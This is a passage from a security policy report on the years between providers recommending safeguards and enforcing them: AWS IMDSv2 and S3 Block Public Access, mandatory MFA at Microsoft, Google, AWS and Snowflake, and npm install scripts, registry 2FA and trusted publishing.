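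AWS had examined real misconfigurations and designed version 2 around them. Version 2 issues a token only in response to a PUT request, which most firewalls that wrongly let outsiders through do not forward. Reverse proxies, which relay outside requests to internal servers, normally add a header with the original sender's address, so version 2 also refuses token requests that contain that header.

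Another precaution covers instances that wrongly act as routers, passing traffic between networks. Every packet on the internet carries a counter, which each device lowers by one when it forwards the packet. If the counter reaches zero, the device discards the packet. Packets usually start at a number such as 64, but the packet with the token starts at 1, so it normally cannot travel beyond the instance.

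AWS argued that this was better than requiring a fixed header, because many real SSRF flaws let attackers set headers too. A critic on dotat.at agreed that version 2 blocked some attacks that Google's and Microsoft's protections did not, but objected that customers had to opt in to enforcement, which would take a lot of work in a large organisation.

Making version 2 optional mattered more than how it was designed. AWS left version 1 running beside it on every instance, including new ones, and described version 1 as "fully secure". An attacker could ignore version 2 and send the old kind of request. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* acknowledged that customers would not have the full protection until they turned version 1 off. The safeguard whose lag matters here is therefore a setting that requires version 2.

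Even with that setting on, malicious software already running on the server can send a PUT request and get a token. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages, takes credentials from the metadata service. Version 2 did not address the 2016 objection that any program on the server can request these credentials.

### Partial defaults from 2022

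AWS moved towards requiring version 2 in small steps, most of which covered only one way of starting a server.

| Date | What changed | Which instances it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Customers can require version 2 | Those whose owners change the setting |
| October 2022 | The publisher of a system image can require it | Those started from such an image |
| March 2023 | Amazon Linux 2023 requires it | Those running that operating system |
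| November 2023 | The console's Quick Start page requires it | Those started from that page |
| March 2024 | Customers can make it their own default | New ones in the regions they choose |
| Mid-2024, as planned | Newly released instance types require it | Those using the new types |
| Later | Customers can have AWS refuse to start any instance that allows version 1 | New ones in accounts that turn this on |

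An instance is a virtual server that starts from a system image, a copy of an operating system and other software. Each instance type has a certain number of processors and amount of memory. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) set out the plan for new types, but customers who keep ordering older types get the older default. The plan also let customers turn version 1 of the metadata service back on for new types.

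The March 2024 control can cover every type, if the customer uses it. AWS (2024) announced it as an account setting, but a customer has to set it separately in each region where it rents servers. According to the security blog christophetd.fr, a choice made for the individual instance took precedence at the time, followed by the customer's regional default and then the image's setting. If none of them required version 2, version 1 stayed on. The blog welcomed the control but said it left "insecure defaults by default".

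The strictest control came later. According to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, once a customer turns on enforcement, new instances that would allow version 1 fail to start, and nobody can turn version 1 back on where it is off. Instances that already allow version 1 continue to do so. An owner can change this setting on a running instance immediately, without a restart, so AWS could technically turn off version 1 for everyone. The obstacle is that some customers' software would stop working.

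### The two lags

AWS first recommended Block Public Access the day it released the feature, so customers could follow the advice immediately. In November 2019, AWS both released version 2 of its instance metadata service and advised customers to require it.

| Safeguard | Recommended | Default lag | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Public Access for S3 | November 2018 | 4 years 5 months | Unfinished after 8 years |
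| Requiring version 2 of the metadata service | November 2019 | Unfinished after 7 years | Unfinished after 7 years |

The console default and the default for new instance types don't count, because neither covered all new resources. Counting the console default would make the first default lag zero, and counting the default for new instance types would make the metadata service's lag about four and a half years. Tafani-Dereeper reported in 2025 that new instances often still accept both versions of the metadata service.

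The start date for the metadata service is debatable. Riancho asked for safer delivery in 2014 but didn't propose session tokens. If that request counts as the recommendation, both lags stand at about twelve years, and AWS offered no safer version for the first five. That start date is reasonable because Google's header had already shown that a protection was feasible. For S3, the 2013 warnings are a poorer starting point because they concerned open buckets in general, which customers could already close.

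If the senators' dates are right, Google and Microsoft did not wait nearly as long as Amazon between offering their metadata protection and requiring it. Their safeguard was simpler and weaker than Amazon's, but they made it compulsory while Amazon left its own optional, so theirs gave more protection to customers who never changed the settings.

### Servers and buckets that kept the old settings

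Datadog has published the best figures on how many AWS customers had either protection. The figures cover Datadog's own customers, more than 600 organisations in 2022 and thousands in later editions, so some of the year-to-year change may reflect changes in the sample. Companies that pay for monitoring may also be more careful than average.

| Year | Instances requiring version 2 | Buckets covered by Block Public Access |
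|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | Not reported |
| 2023 | 21% | 73% |
| 2024 | 32% | 79% |
| 2025 | About half | Levelling off |
| 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

In 2022, three years after version 2 was released, 93% of instances did not require it. An attacker could have taken credentials only from those that also had a role and ran a program that an outsider could trick. Few owners had used the setting while it was purely optional. The rise from Datadog (2023) onwards coincides with AWS's partial defaults, and Datadog attributes it partly to those defaults and partly to wider awareness.

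Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 42% of running instances launched in the two weeks before the survey required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. The other 58% of the new instances still accepted version 1. Servers are easier to replace than cars, and each replacement is a chance to pick up the new setting, but owners who keep a server running for years miss that chance.

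Many of these owners could apparently have required version 2 without trouble. Over two weeks, 70% of instances used only version 2, but just 32% required it. On those figures, at least 38% of instances could have had this requirement turned on but did not. The true share may be lower, because Datadog looked at activity logs that show how a program obtained the credentials it used. These logs could miss a script that uses version 1 only to look up the server's name. Two weeks is also too short to reliably catch a job that runs once a month.

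Turning off version 1 on the remaining servers can take considerable work. A company has to find the software that still uses version 1, work out which team owns it, and get that team to update it before turning version 1 off, according to Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024). AWS counts the version 1 requests from each instance, but one instance may run many applications, and the count does not show which of them made the requests. At the messaging company Slack, new servers used the metadata service to set themselves up, and many different teams owned the servers, according to Slack's *Our Journey Migrating to AWS IMDSv2*. The work involved explains why AWS did not turn version 1 off for everyone in 2019, but it is a poor reason for leaving version 1 on in new accounts, which had no old software to break.

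Between 2023 and 2024 the share of buckets with the block rose by six points, but the share that anyone could read stayed at about 1.5%. Datadog had put that share at about 2% in 2022, when 36% of organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket. The block seems to have spread mostly to buckets that were already private, where it guards against future mistakes. The 2023 default did not cover buckets that were already open, whether on purpose or by mistake. Tafani-Dereeper notes that public storage was still leaking medical records, database backups and financial records in 2025.

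Attackers are still looking for servers that accept version 1. On 19 August 2026, *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* (Ullrich, 2026) reported a widespread scan that sent websites the metadata address as a link to fetch. The scan seemed to target any program that might respond, rather than a particular one. Such scans may have more to find, because AI models have made software flaws much easier to discover. The 2026 Datadog study found that the median cloud service had 16 known serious vulnerabilities in November, up from 4 in February. Most of these are probably not SSRF flaws, but a single SSRF flaw can be enough for an attacker to steal credentials from an old server that still accepts version 1.

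## Compulsory second factors for cloud accounts, 2019 to 2026

Someone who has an administrator's password can get into a cloud account without finding any software flaw. The usual protection is multi-factor authentication (MFA), often a password plus a code from the user's phone. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, all offered MFA before they required it. Most of their requirements took effect between 2024 and 2026, and all have gaps.

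### What a second factor stops

Attackers usually try a few common passwords on thousands of accounts, or try passwords stolen from one website on others. Both methods fail if signing in also requires something only the user has, usually a phone or a small hardware key.

Codes are weaker against phishing. An attacker can trick a user into typing a password and a code into a fake sign-in page, then enter both on the real site before the code expires. Codes sent by text message are also vulnerable to SIM swaps, in which a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the codes directly.

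Hardware security keys and passkeys (which do the same job from a phone or computer) leave an attacker with nothing useful to pass on to the real site. When the user registers, the device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in the site sends a random number, the device signs it, and the site checks the signature. The browser ties the signature to the address of the site that requested it, so a signature made for a fake site does not work on the real one.

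Even a passkey doesn't help if malware copies the token that keeps a user signed in. MFA also doesn't suit programs, which can't respond to a prompt on a phone.

### Where the 99% figure comes from

Microsoft's *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* (2019) says that "MFA can block over 99.9 percent of account compromise attacks". The number came from Microsoft's own records of hacked accounts. The company's head of identity security told a conference that more than 99.9% of hacked business accounts had no MFA (WeLiveSecurity, 2020). That is the share of victims without MFA, not the share of attacks that MFA blocks. Only 11% of business accounts had MFA at the time, so most victims would have lacked it even if it were useless. But accounts with MFA made up at most 0.1% of victims, so their risk was about 99.2% lower than that of accounts without it.

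A more careful study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), reached almost the same number. It examined business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Microsoft specialists reviewed a sample and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without. To estimate the total number of compromised accounts, the researchers used a method that epidemiologists use to correct for under-reporting. They estimated what share of all cases the reviewers had found, and divided the confirmed cases by that share.

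| | Confirmed cases | Estimated share found | Estimated total | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | About 2.6% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | About 0.21% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%. This depends heavily on the estimate that reviewers found a share of the cases with MFA twelve times as large as the share they found of the cases without it. If they had found the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. Organisations that use MFA may also be more careful in other ways. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product.

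A separate test in the same study is less open to these objections. The researchers found 7,861 accounts with MFA where an attacker had the right password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attempts. It failed in 1.66% of cases when the second factor was a text message and in just under 1% when it was Microsoft's phone app.

Most of these attacks were probably automated or aimed at large numbers of people. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Doerfler and colleagues at Google, in which extra sign-in checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. So 99% is a fair figure for an ordinary account but too high for someone targeted by a skilled attacker.

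### From advice to defaults at Microsoft

Microsoft started with consumers. From 2013, anyone with a personal account, such as Outlook.com or Xbox, had 60 days to register a second way of proving their identity, like a phone number. People who missed the deadline could not sign in until they registered one. Microsoft then used this second method to check suspicious sign-ins. Teams inside the company expected users to hate the requirement. Ten years later, Microsoft reported that account hacking had fallen by more than 80% and that customer retention had improved by more than 5%.

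Organisations were harder to move to MFA because their own administrators set the sign-in rules, and many were short of money and staff. Microsoft ran promotional campaigns, and in 2018 it made MFA free. A year later, 1.8% of users had it. The company calculated that, at that rate, full adoption would take another 50 years.

In October 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults" for new tenants (a tenant is one customer organisation's set of accounts). These make every user register for multi-factor authentication (MFA), ask for it mostly when someone uses a new device or app, and block older email programs that cannot ask for it. Weinert (2020) explained in *Introducing security defaults* that most small businesses "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". From June 2022 Microsoft extended the defaults to existing tenants that had never changed a security setting.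 Administrators could delay the change for 14 days or refuse it. More than 80% of new tenants and 94% of the existing ones kept the defaults on.

| Date | What Microsoft had done by then | Organisational users with MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Promoted it and sold it | 0.7% |
| 2019 | Made it free | 1.8% |
| Early 2020 | Begun security defaults for new tenants | 9% to 11% |
| After the pandemic began | Continued the defaults while many people worked from home | Over 25% |
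| November 2023 | Extended the defaults to some existing tenants | Just over 37% |
| February 2024 | Continued that extension | 38% |

The first rows are not strictly comparable. The 0.7% figure covers people active in a given month, the 9% covers anyone who ever used MFA, and the 11% covers accounts with it enabled. Some of the jump in early 2020 therefore comes from the change of definition, since security defaults had reached only about 65,000 tenants. The later growth is easier to attribute to the defaults, which accounted for more than half of all MFA use in Microsoft's system by November 2023.

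Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reports that tenants with security defaults had 80% fewer compromises than tenants overall. This reduction is well short of 99%, but the comparison group included organisations that had set up MFA themselves, and the defaults do not require a second factor at every sign-in.

A fair estimate of the default lag is three to six years, though it depends on which advice it is measured from. Measuring from Microsoft's 2019 post would give only two months, but that would ignore the campaigns Microsoft had begun between late 2014 and 2017. In January 2020, the company also still described covering all new tenants as a future step.

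### Google's automatic enrolment

Google has offered consumers its second factor, 2-Step Verification, since 2011 and started turning it on for them ten years later. Fortune (2021) reported that Google planned to enrol 150 million accounts by the end of that year and to require 2-Step Verification for YouTube creators from 1 November.

Google met the target. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that compromises fell by 50% among the enrolled users. SC Magazine describes the result as a comparison with accounts Google had not enrolled. Google chose which accounts to enrol and did not explain how it made the comparison, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

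Google's halving is a much smaller reduction than Microsoft's 99%. One likely reason is that Google already asked for extra proof when a sign-in looked suspicious, so the other accounts had more than a password protecting them. The figure is still useful because it estimates how much changing the default added to existing protections for people who had not chosen MFA themselves. By November 2024, 70% of Google users had MFA.

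### The Azure mandate

An organisation could still turn security defaults off. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it would require MFA on Azure, with no opt-out, as part of its company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. The announcement referred to "all Azure users", and customers took it literally. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft To require Multifactor Authentication for Azure Users* (2024) reports that one customer, a group of schools for children with special needs, said its students could not possibly comply. Microsoft then clarified that the rule applied only to people who manage Azure resources, such as servers and databases. Students who only used an app running on Azure would see no change.

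Enforcement was due to start in July 2024, but in August Microsoft set out a later schedule in two phases. Phase 1 began in October 2024 and covered the websites where administrators manage Azure. Phase 2 covered command-line tools and other software that creates, changes or deletes resources. Microsoft planned it for early 2025 and started it on 1 October 2025. Microsoft separately began gradual enforcement on the administration website for Microsoft 365, its office software, in February 2025. From 9 February 2026 nobody could sign in there without MFA. Microsoft (2026) gave administrators a month's notice of that date.

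Microsoft says the Azure website requirement reached 100% of tenants in March 2025. That figure counts organisations subject to the rule, so it cannot be compared with the 38% of users from a year earlier. It also seems inconsistent with Microsoft's offer to let customers with "complex environments or technical barriers" postpone phase 1 until 30 September 2025. They could postpone phase 2 until 1 July 2026.

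Microsoft therefore took nine to twelve years from its early campaigns to enforce MFA for people who manage Azure. It still does not enforce MFA for the far larger number who only read email or edit documents, because their employers can turn it off. Microsoft also exempts its separate clouds for the US government and some other customers.

Microsoft has since started to replace the weaker kinds of second factor. On 1 September 2026 it began making passkeys the default for users who had relied on codes sent by text message or phone call, and on 1 February 2027 it will stop delivering those codes itself. Organisations that still need them will have to pay a telecoms company. Microsoft (2026) cites as a reason phishing campaigns written with AI, in which as many as 54% of recipients clicked, against about 12% for ordinary campaigns. When more people click, more of them type their codes into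 fake pages, which MFA by text message cannot prevent.

### Snowflake's customers and the 2024 thefts

Snowflake changed its rules after an attack on its customers. In 2024 a criminal group signed in to their accounts with passwords that malware had collected from other computers. The group did not break into Snowflake itself. The security firm Mandiant found that about 165 organisations were affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. They included the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster. CyberScoop reported that the group looked for accounts without MFA, and that some of the passwords still worked although they were several years old.

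That June, Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require MFA. MFA became the default for new customer accounts about four months later, in October 2024. For existing customers, Snowflake first promised to block password-only sign-ins by November 2025. It later moved the date to August 2026, and then to October 2026 after customers complained that the steps were too complicated.

Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out three steps. Between September 2025 and January 2026, people using a password on Snowflake's own website had to add a second factor. They could still use a password alone to connect from other software, such as business intelligence tools. New users lost that exemption between May and July 2026, and existing users between August and October. So for almost two years after the October 2024 change, a new employee at an existing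 customer could still reach the data with only a password.

Snowflake's final step also bans programs from logging in with passwords. This affects other companies' products. Keboola, which moves data in and out of Snowflake, warned its customers that older connections would stop working from 7 September 2026 (*Snowflake Blocks All Password Authentication*). Trial accounts can still use a password alone, and so can reader accounts, which give outsiders access to shared data.

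### Amazon's root users and Google Cloud

AWS chose a much narrower group, the root users. Each AWS account has one root user, who can do anything in it. In late 2023, AWS announced in *Secure by Design* that root users would need MFA. It had already made MFA easier to adopt by giving free security keys to some American customers since 2021 and, since 2022, letting each user register up to eight devices, so that losing one no longer meant losing access.

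AWS began requiring MFA for root users in May 2024, starting with the accounts that large organisations use to manage their other accounts. It extended the requirement to standalone accounts in June 2024 and to all remaining types by June 2025 (AWS, 2025). Between April and October 2024, more than 750,000 root users turned on MFA. AWS also gave organisations a way to delete the root passwords of the other accounts they manage, which is safer because it leaves no password to steal.

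The rule doesn't cover anyone else who signs in to AWS. Many companies have staff sign in through a central system that may require MFA, but Datadog found in 2026 that 37% of organisations still had people signing in with usernames and passwords held in AWS itself.

Google Cloud promised the most and has fallen furthest behind schedule. *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, November 2024) announced that MFA would be required from early 2025 for everyone who signed in with a password, and by the end of that year for everyone who signed in through another company's system. It cited the sensitivity of cloud systems and the number of attacks that start with phishing or stolen credentials. Google owns Mandiant, which had investigated the Snowflake thefts in summer 2024.

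Google Cloud began requiring a second factor for personal accounts in May 2025. The requirement reached existing organisations whose staff sign in with Google passwords only on 20 October 2026, and they can take another 90 days to comply. Google Cloud still lists the date for users of other sign-in systems as "to be announced". The 2024 plan included the command-line tool, but the tool has no requirement of its own. An organisation can also opt out of the requirement entirely.

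| Accounts covered | Announced | Binding on existing customers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure administrators | May 2024 | October 2024 to July 2026 | Government clouds; viewing resources with command-line tools |
| AWS root users | Late 2023 | May 2024 to June 2025 | All other users |
| Google Cloud users | November 2024 | From May 2025, unfinished | Organisations that opt out; other companies' sign-in systems |
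| Snowflake users | June 2024 | September 2025 to October 2026 | Trial and reader accounts |

### Warnings, postponements and what might break

Microsoft gave Azure administrators 60 days' notice by email, and Google gives its customers at least 90. Administrators cannot tell from a notice what will stop working, so Microsoft also uses a report-only mode, which records for 90 days which sign-ins a new rule would have affected, without blocking them. In February 2026, Snowflake released a similar aid, a page that lists each user who does not yet comply and explains how to fix the problem.

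The main worry was that the requirement would break automation. Many companies had written scripts that sign in as if they were employees, using a username and password stored in the script. These scripts fail when the system asks for a code from a phone, and jobs that depend on them, such as the nightly backup, may stop. Companies can fix this by giving each script its own identity, which the Azure rule exempts, but they first have to find all the scripts, which may be years old.

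Organisations keep emergency accounts, known as break-glass accounts, for when the normal sign-in system fails. They often excluded these accounts from MFA so that a phone outage could not lock everyone out. Microsoft considered exempting them but decided to require MFA, because a thief could do as much damage with one of them as with any other administrator's account. It recommends using a passkey or a certificate, neither of which needs a phone signal.

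Some delay for scripts was reasonable. But a postponement on Azure applied to the whole tenant, so it also delayed the requirement for administrators who could have registered a phone in five minutes. Snowflake handled this better by setting separate rules for people and programs, although it too let people connect from other software using passwords until 2026.

### Access keys that need no second factor

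Programs outside a cloud provider's network often prove their identity with an access key, a long-lived credential that works like a password for software. The provider does not ask for a second factor with the key, and the new rules for Azure, AWS and Google Cloud do not cover these keys.

Keys are getting older on two of the three services. Datadog looked at identities with at least one working key and counted those whose key was more than three years old.

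| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 20% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | About 17% | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra applications | Not given here; peaked at about 17% in 2024 | About 13% |

Companies are keeping old long-lived keys and still creating new ones. Of the AWS users, 43% had a key created in the past year, as did 41% of the Google accounts and 66% of Microsoft's applications. Some of the new Microsoft keys may belong to scripts that companies moved out of employees' accounts because of the Azure mandate, since an application can have its own identity and still prove it with a long-lived secret. A company that made this switch has complied with the rule but still has a credential that a thief can use without a second factor.

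Temporary credentials are safer than long-lived keys, and many outside systems that build and release code can now get them, as servers inside a cloud do. Customers can also forbid new long-lived keys, but they have to turn that rule on themselves. Providers of AI services now issue similar keys.

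## Package managers and install scripts, 2016 to 2025

Package registries, the public stores from which developers install other people's code, also rely on passwords and long-lived keys. Someone who steals the publisher's credentials for a popular package can send malicious code to everyone who installs it. On npm, the largest registry and the standard one for JavaScript, that code could run during installation because npm ran packages' install scripts automatically. The developer Sam Saccone warned npm about this in January 2016. Users could already turn the scripts off, but npm left them on by default until version 12, in July 2026.

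### What one install command runs

To use someone else's package, a developer types "npm install" and the package's name. The npm program, which shares its name with the registry, downloads that package, the packages it depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on. In *npm hydra worm disclosure*, Saccone counted 463 indirect dependencies in PhoneGap, a tool for building phone apps. A total of 276 npm accounts could publish new versions of one or more of those packages.

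By default, npm accepts a range of versions for each dependency, so the next install usually picks up a new release in that range without anyone choosing it. This delivers malicious releases as quickly as security fixes. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, but in 2016 npm users had to create one by hand.

A package can also include install scripts, commands that npm runs before, during or after installation. Many are useful, for example for compiling code for the developer's machine or fetching a program built for its operating system. But the scripts run with all the developer's permissions, so they can read files and stored passwords and send data over the internet. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites earlier findings that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 others, and that only 2.2% of packages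 have install scripts. At that rate, about ten of PhoneGap's 463 dependencies would have had one.

### The worm that Saccone described

Saccone noticed that install scripts could publish packages as well as read files. Once a developer had logged in to npm, the program kept them logged in until they logged out by hand, and any script could use that login. With automatic updates, this was enough for a worm:

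1. The attacker persuades someone who publishes packages to install an infected one.
2. The install script uses that person's saved login to publish a new package containing the worm.
3. It adds the new package as a dependency to everything else the person publishes, and releases each of those packages again as a bug fix.
4. Other developers receive the "fixes" at their next install, and the script runs on their computers. Any of them who publish packages spread the worm further.

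To infect PhoneGap, the worm needed to reach only one of the 276 account holders.

Saccone sent npm this description and a working demonstration on 4 January 2016, and asked it to make logins expire, require a second factor for publishing, and tell users to log out. Saccone also advised users to log out, lock their dependency versions, and install with the "ignore-scripts" option. Four days later, npm confirmed that install scripts worked as intended and that it had no plans to change them.

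The CERT Coordination Center, which publicises software flaws in the United States, made the warning official on 26 March in *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). The center repeated Saccone's advice to users but knew of no practical solution. The recommendation to leave install scripts off can reasonably be dated to this note. Users already had that option, so the whole delay that followed was in changing the default.

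### npm's reply and the objection to it

In its statement to the center, npm argued that install scripts were intrinsic to how it and many other package managers worked. Anything short of disabling them would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do, which no method can do reliably in every case. npm chose to rely on responding quickly. It monitored how often people published, and if a worm appeared, it could halt all publishing and then restore the last good version of each package.

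npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* set out the trade-off for users: "the utility of having installation scripts is greater than the risk of worms". It gave them a command that would turn scripts off permanently, and promised to keep reviewing the decision. It also pointed out that a malicious package could still do harm later, when the developer ran its main code.

In *Defeating the npm worm* (2016), David Bruant objected that npm had not changed any defaults. He argued that people who joined npm later would never see the warnings, and those who reinstalled it would forget to turn install scripts off again. Removing bad packages would come too late for anyone who had already installed them, and a worm could avoid setting off the alarm by publishing at a normal rate.

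Bruant also opposed disabling scripts in npm, because developers would then run the useful ones by hand without reading them, and proposed confining them instead. A script could write to the project's folder, except for the file listing its dependencies, and could not read the developer's other files. Bruant built a prototype that stopped a harmless test worm from altering that file, but it wasn't ready for general use because it needed administrator rights and depended on Docker, a tool for isolating programs. Bruant suggested offering confinement as an option, testing it on many packages, and making it the default after about a year.

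That plan dealt with npm's main argument because it didn't require anyone to predict what a script would do. npm's estimate of the risk had some basis, since no large worm of this kind appeared until Shai-Hulud in 2025, but attackers could profit from install scripts without a worm.

### The eslint-scope theft and the opt-out years

On 12 July 2018 an attacker logged in to the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) explains that the maintainer had used the same password on several sites and not turned on two-factor authentication. The attacker published a malicious version of the package eslint-scope with an install script that copied developers' npm login tokens. A user noticed after 37 minutes, and npm removed the package 80 minutes later.

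npm estimated that the script could have exposed about 4,500 accounts by then, according to Node Weekly's *A High Level Post Mortem of the eslint-scope Security Incident*. npm cancelled every token issued before that afternoon. Like Saccone's worm, the attack used one publisher's account to collect the logins of others, but unlike the worm, it did not automatically publish anything with them. The attacker's script failed if the file containing the token had more than one line, a mistake that spared some victims.

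npm responded quickly, as it had promised in 2016, but it still did not change the default. npm's *Community questions following the eslint security incident* again told worried users about the option to turn scripts off, and warned that some packages would not install properly without them. It added that if npm removed install scripts, attackers would put the same code in the main part of the package. Many would have, but that would still have helped, because npm ran install scripts even for packages whose main code the developer never used.

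Nobody seems to have published a count of developers who turned install scripts off. They were probably a small minority, since few developers turned on npm's optional two-factor authentication, even though it broke much less.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) also supports part of npm's argument. It searched install scripts for warning signs, such as commands that download files or references to the system's password file. It found 74 suspicious packages, but only 11 were malicious, so a filter that blocked all 74 would have stopped 63 legitimate ones. This is a good reason not to guess which scripts are safe, but it doesn't justify running all of them, because a package manager can block every script and let the developer approve the few that a project needs.

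### Rival package managers block scripts first

pnpm, a rival program that installs packages from the same registry, did this in version 10, in January 2025. The immediate cause was an attack on Rspack, a tool for bundling JavaScript, in which an install script secretly mined cryptocurrency. Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, reports that pnpm's lead maintainer, Zoltan Kochan, faced a "tsunami of requests" after each such incident. Most people who answered Kochan's poll wanted scripts blocked.

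Competition also influenced pnpm's decision. Bun, a newer rival, already blocked install scripts, and Kochan expected it to advertise itself as safer. "I really don't think we have a choice," Kochan said. Deno, another newcomer, also makes developers name the packages whose scripts may run. The maintainers of Yarn, an older alternative, were still considering a similar change when pnpm made its own.

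The new default broke some projects. Two widely used packages, esbuild and sharp, rely on install scripts to fetch a program built for the user's operating system. pnpm printed a warning and offered a command for approving these scripts, but the command required someone to respond at the keyboard, so it was useless on unattended build servers. One small project recorded this problem in *pnpm 10 Blocks Build Scripts by Default* and had to list the approved packages in its settings instead. Some users complained that pnpm was no longer a drop-in replacement for npm. Brandon Cheng, a contributor, predicted that the adjustment would be painful but that everyone would be grateful in about a year.

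The first version also had a gap, because packages that came directly from a code repository instead of the registry could still run one kind of script. Kochan later closed it with *pnpm 10.26*. According to pnpm (2025), developers can now limit approval to a particular version of a package, so approving one version does not also approve a later, malicious update.

pnpm's default lag was almost nine years, counted from the March 2016 note. Existing projects got the protection when they upgraded to version 10, so the change did not leave the installed base out for good. But *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) found that more JavaScript projects still used npm than pnpm, and npm went on running every script. It had the most users to upset, while its newer rivals could win users by being safer.

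### Second factors for publishers

A script can do damage only if someone publishes it, so Saccone had asked for two-factor authentication (2FA) on publishing. npm offered it on 4 October 2017. In the announcement, nine months before the eslint-scope theft, npm asked developers to set it up "now (please)" and said that leaked npm credentials had never caused a major security incident.

Few developers followed the advice. A ZDNet headline in January 2020 read *Only 9.27% of all npm developers use 2FA*. GitHub, the code-hosting company that bought npm that year, reported a figure of 6.44% of npm users in May 2022. The two percentages may count different groups, so they don't prove that use fell. Adoption was also low at Google. Rashid (2022), in *GitHub to Developers*, points out that fewer than 10% of active Gmail accounts had a second factor seven years after Google introduced it.

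After several account takeovers, GitHub (2021) announced that it would require 2FA for the publishers of popular npm packages. It started with the top 100 packages in February 2022 and planned to add the rest of the top 500 at the end of May. In November it extended the requirement to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents, according to GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022). For everyone else, 2FA was still optional in mid-2025.

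PyPI, the main registry for Python, started later and went further. It added 2FA in 2019 with a grant from the Open Technology Fund, and in January 2020 it told all maintainers that they should start using it (PyPI, 2020). In July 2022 it announced that it would require 2FA for the top 1% of projects, and it offered their maintainers 4,000 free security keys, paid for by Google. Some people welcomed the requirement, others moved their code elsewhere, and some argued that volunteers should not have to do unpaid work to protect companies.

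In May 2023, PyPI extended the 2FA rule to everyone who maintains a project. PyPI (2023) reasoned that an attacker needs to compromise only one of a victim's dependencies, however obscure. It answered the complaint about companies by pointing out that they can hire experts to clean up after an attack, while individual developers have to do it alone. PyPI had also become more confident that it could handle the support work, because it had funding for a full-time security engineer and GitHub's plans meant that many Python developers would soon need 2FA anyway.

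Later in 2023, PyPI began requiring new users to turn on 2FA before they could manage any project. It extended the rule to all existing users on 1 January 2024 (Fiedler, 2024, in *2FA Required for PyPI*). The rule did not affect people who only install packages, because they do not need an account.

| Registry | 2FA first recommended | Required for new users | Required for existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
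| npm | October 2017 | Not by mid-2025 | Publishers of high-impact packages from November 2022; others not by mid-2025 |
| PyPI | 2019 | 2023 | January 2024 |

PyPI's default lag was about four years, and its enforcement lag was between four and five years. npm took five years to cover the publishers of its most important packages, and after almost eight years it still had not covered the others. Saccone's example supports PyPI's approach, since PhoneGap could have been infected through any one of 276 accounts, whether or not it belonged to a famous developer.

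Uptake was far higher once 2FA became compulsory. About 88% of the top-100 npm maintainers had it three months after their deadline, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). GitHub also introduced a requirement on its main code-hosting site, where 16.5% of active users had 2FA in May 2022. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors told to adopt 2FA in 2023 did so. These contributors had influential projects or permissions, so they may have been more willing than the average user. Among all active contributors, the number with 2FA rose by 54%.

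Support requests about 2FA fell by a third, although GitHub had expected them to rise. It had redesigned the sign-up process beforehand, and 28 days after setup it asked users to check that their second factor still worked. A quarter of them then needed to fix a problem that could otherwise have locked them out.

### Trusted publishing

A second factor protects a publisher who signs in by hand, but many projects publish from an automated build system. These systems usually stored a long-lived token, which had the same weakness as a cloud access key. Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in April 2023, removes the need to store that token.

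The maintainer tells the registry which automated job, in which code repository, may publish the package. When the job runs, the service hosting the job issues a signed statement of the job's identity. The registry checks the signature and compares the job's details with those the maintainer registered. If both checks pass, the registry gives the job a temporary token for uploading, much as the metadata service gives temporary credentials to a cloud server.

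Trusted publishing also made PyPI's 2FA rule easier to accept, because it simplified uploading, the task maintainers perform most often. RubyGems, the Ruby registry, adopted trusted publishing in December 2023. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, followed in July 2025, more than two years after PyPI.

Trusted publishing began as an option at each registry. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub says that npm had meant to let it spread "organically", but that attacks persuaded the company to urge every project to adopt it. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) looked for evidence of trusted publishing in packages released between April 2024 and September 2026. Of the sampled packages, 40% on PyPI and 13% on crates.io had used a trusted publisher for at least one release. The true shares are probably lower, because the samples favoured packages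 with frequent releases, which are more likely to use automation.

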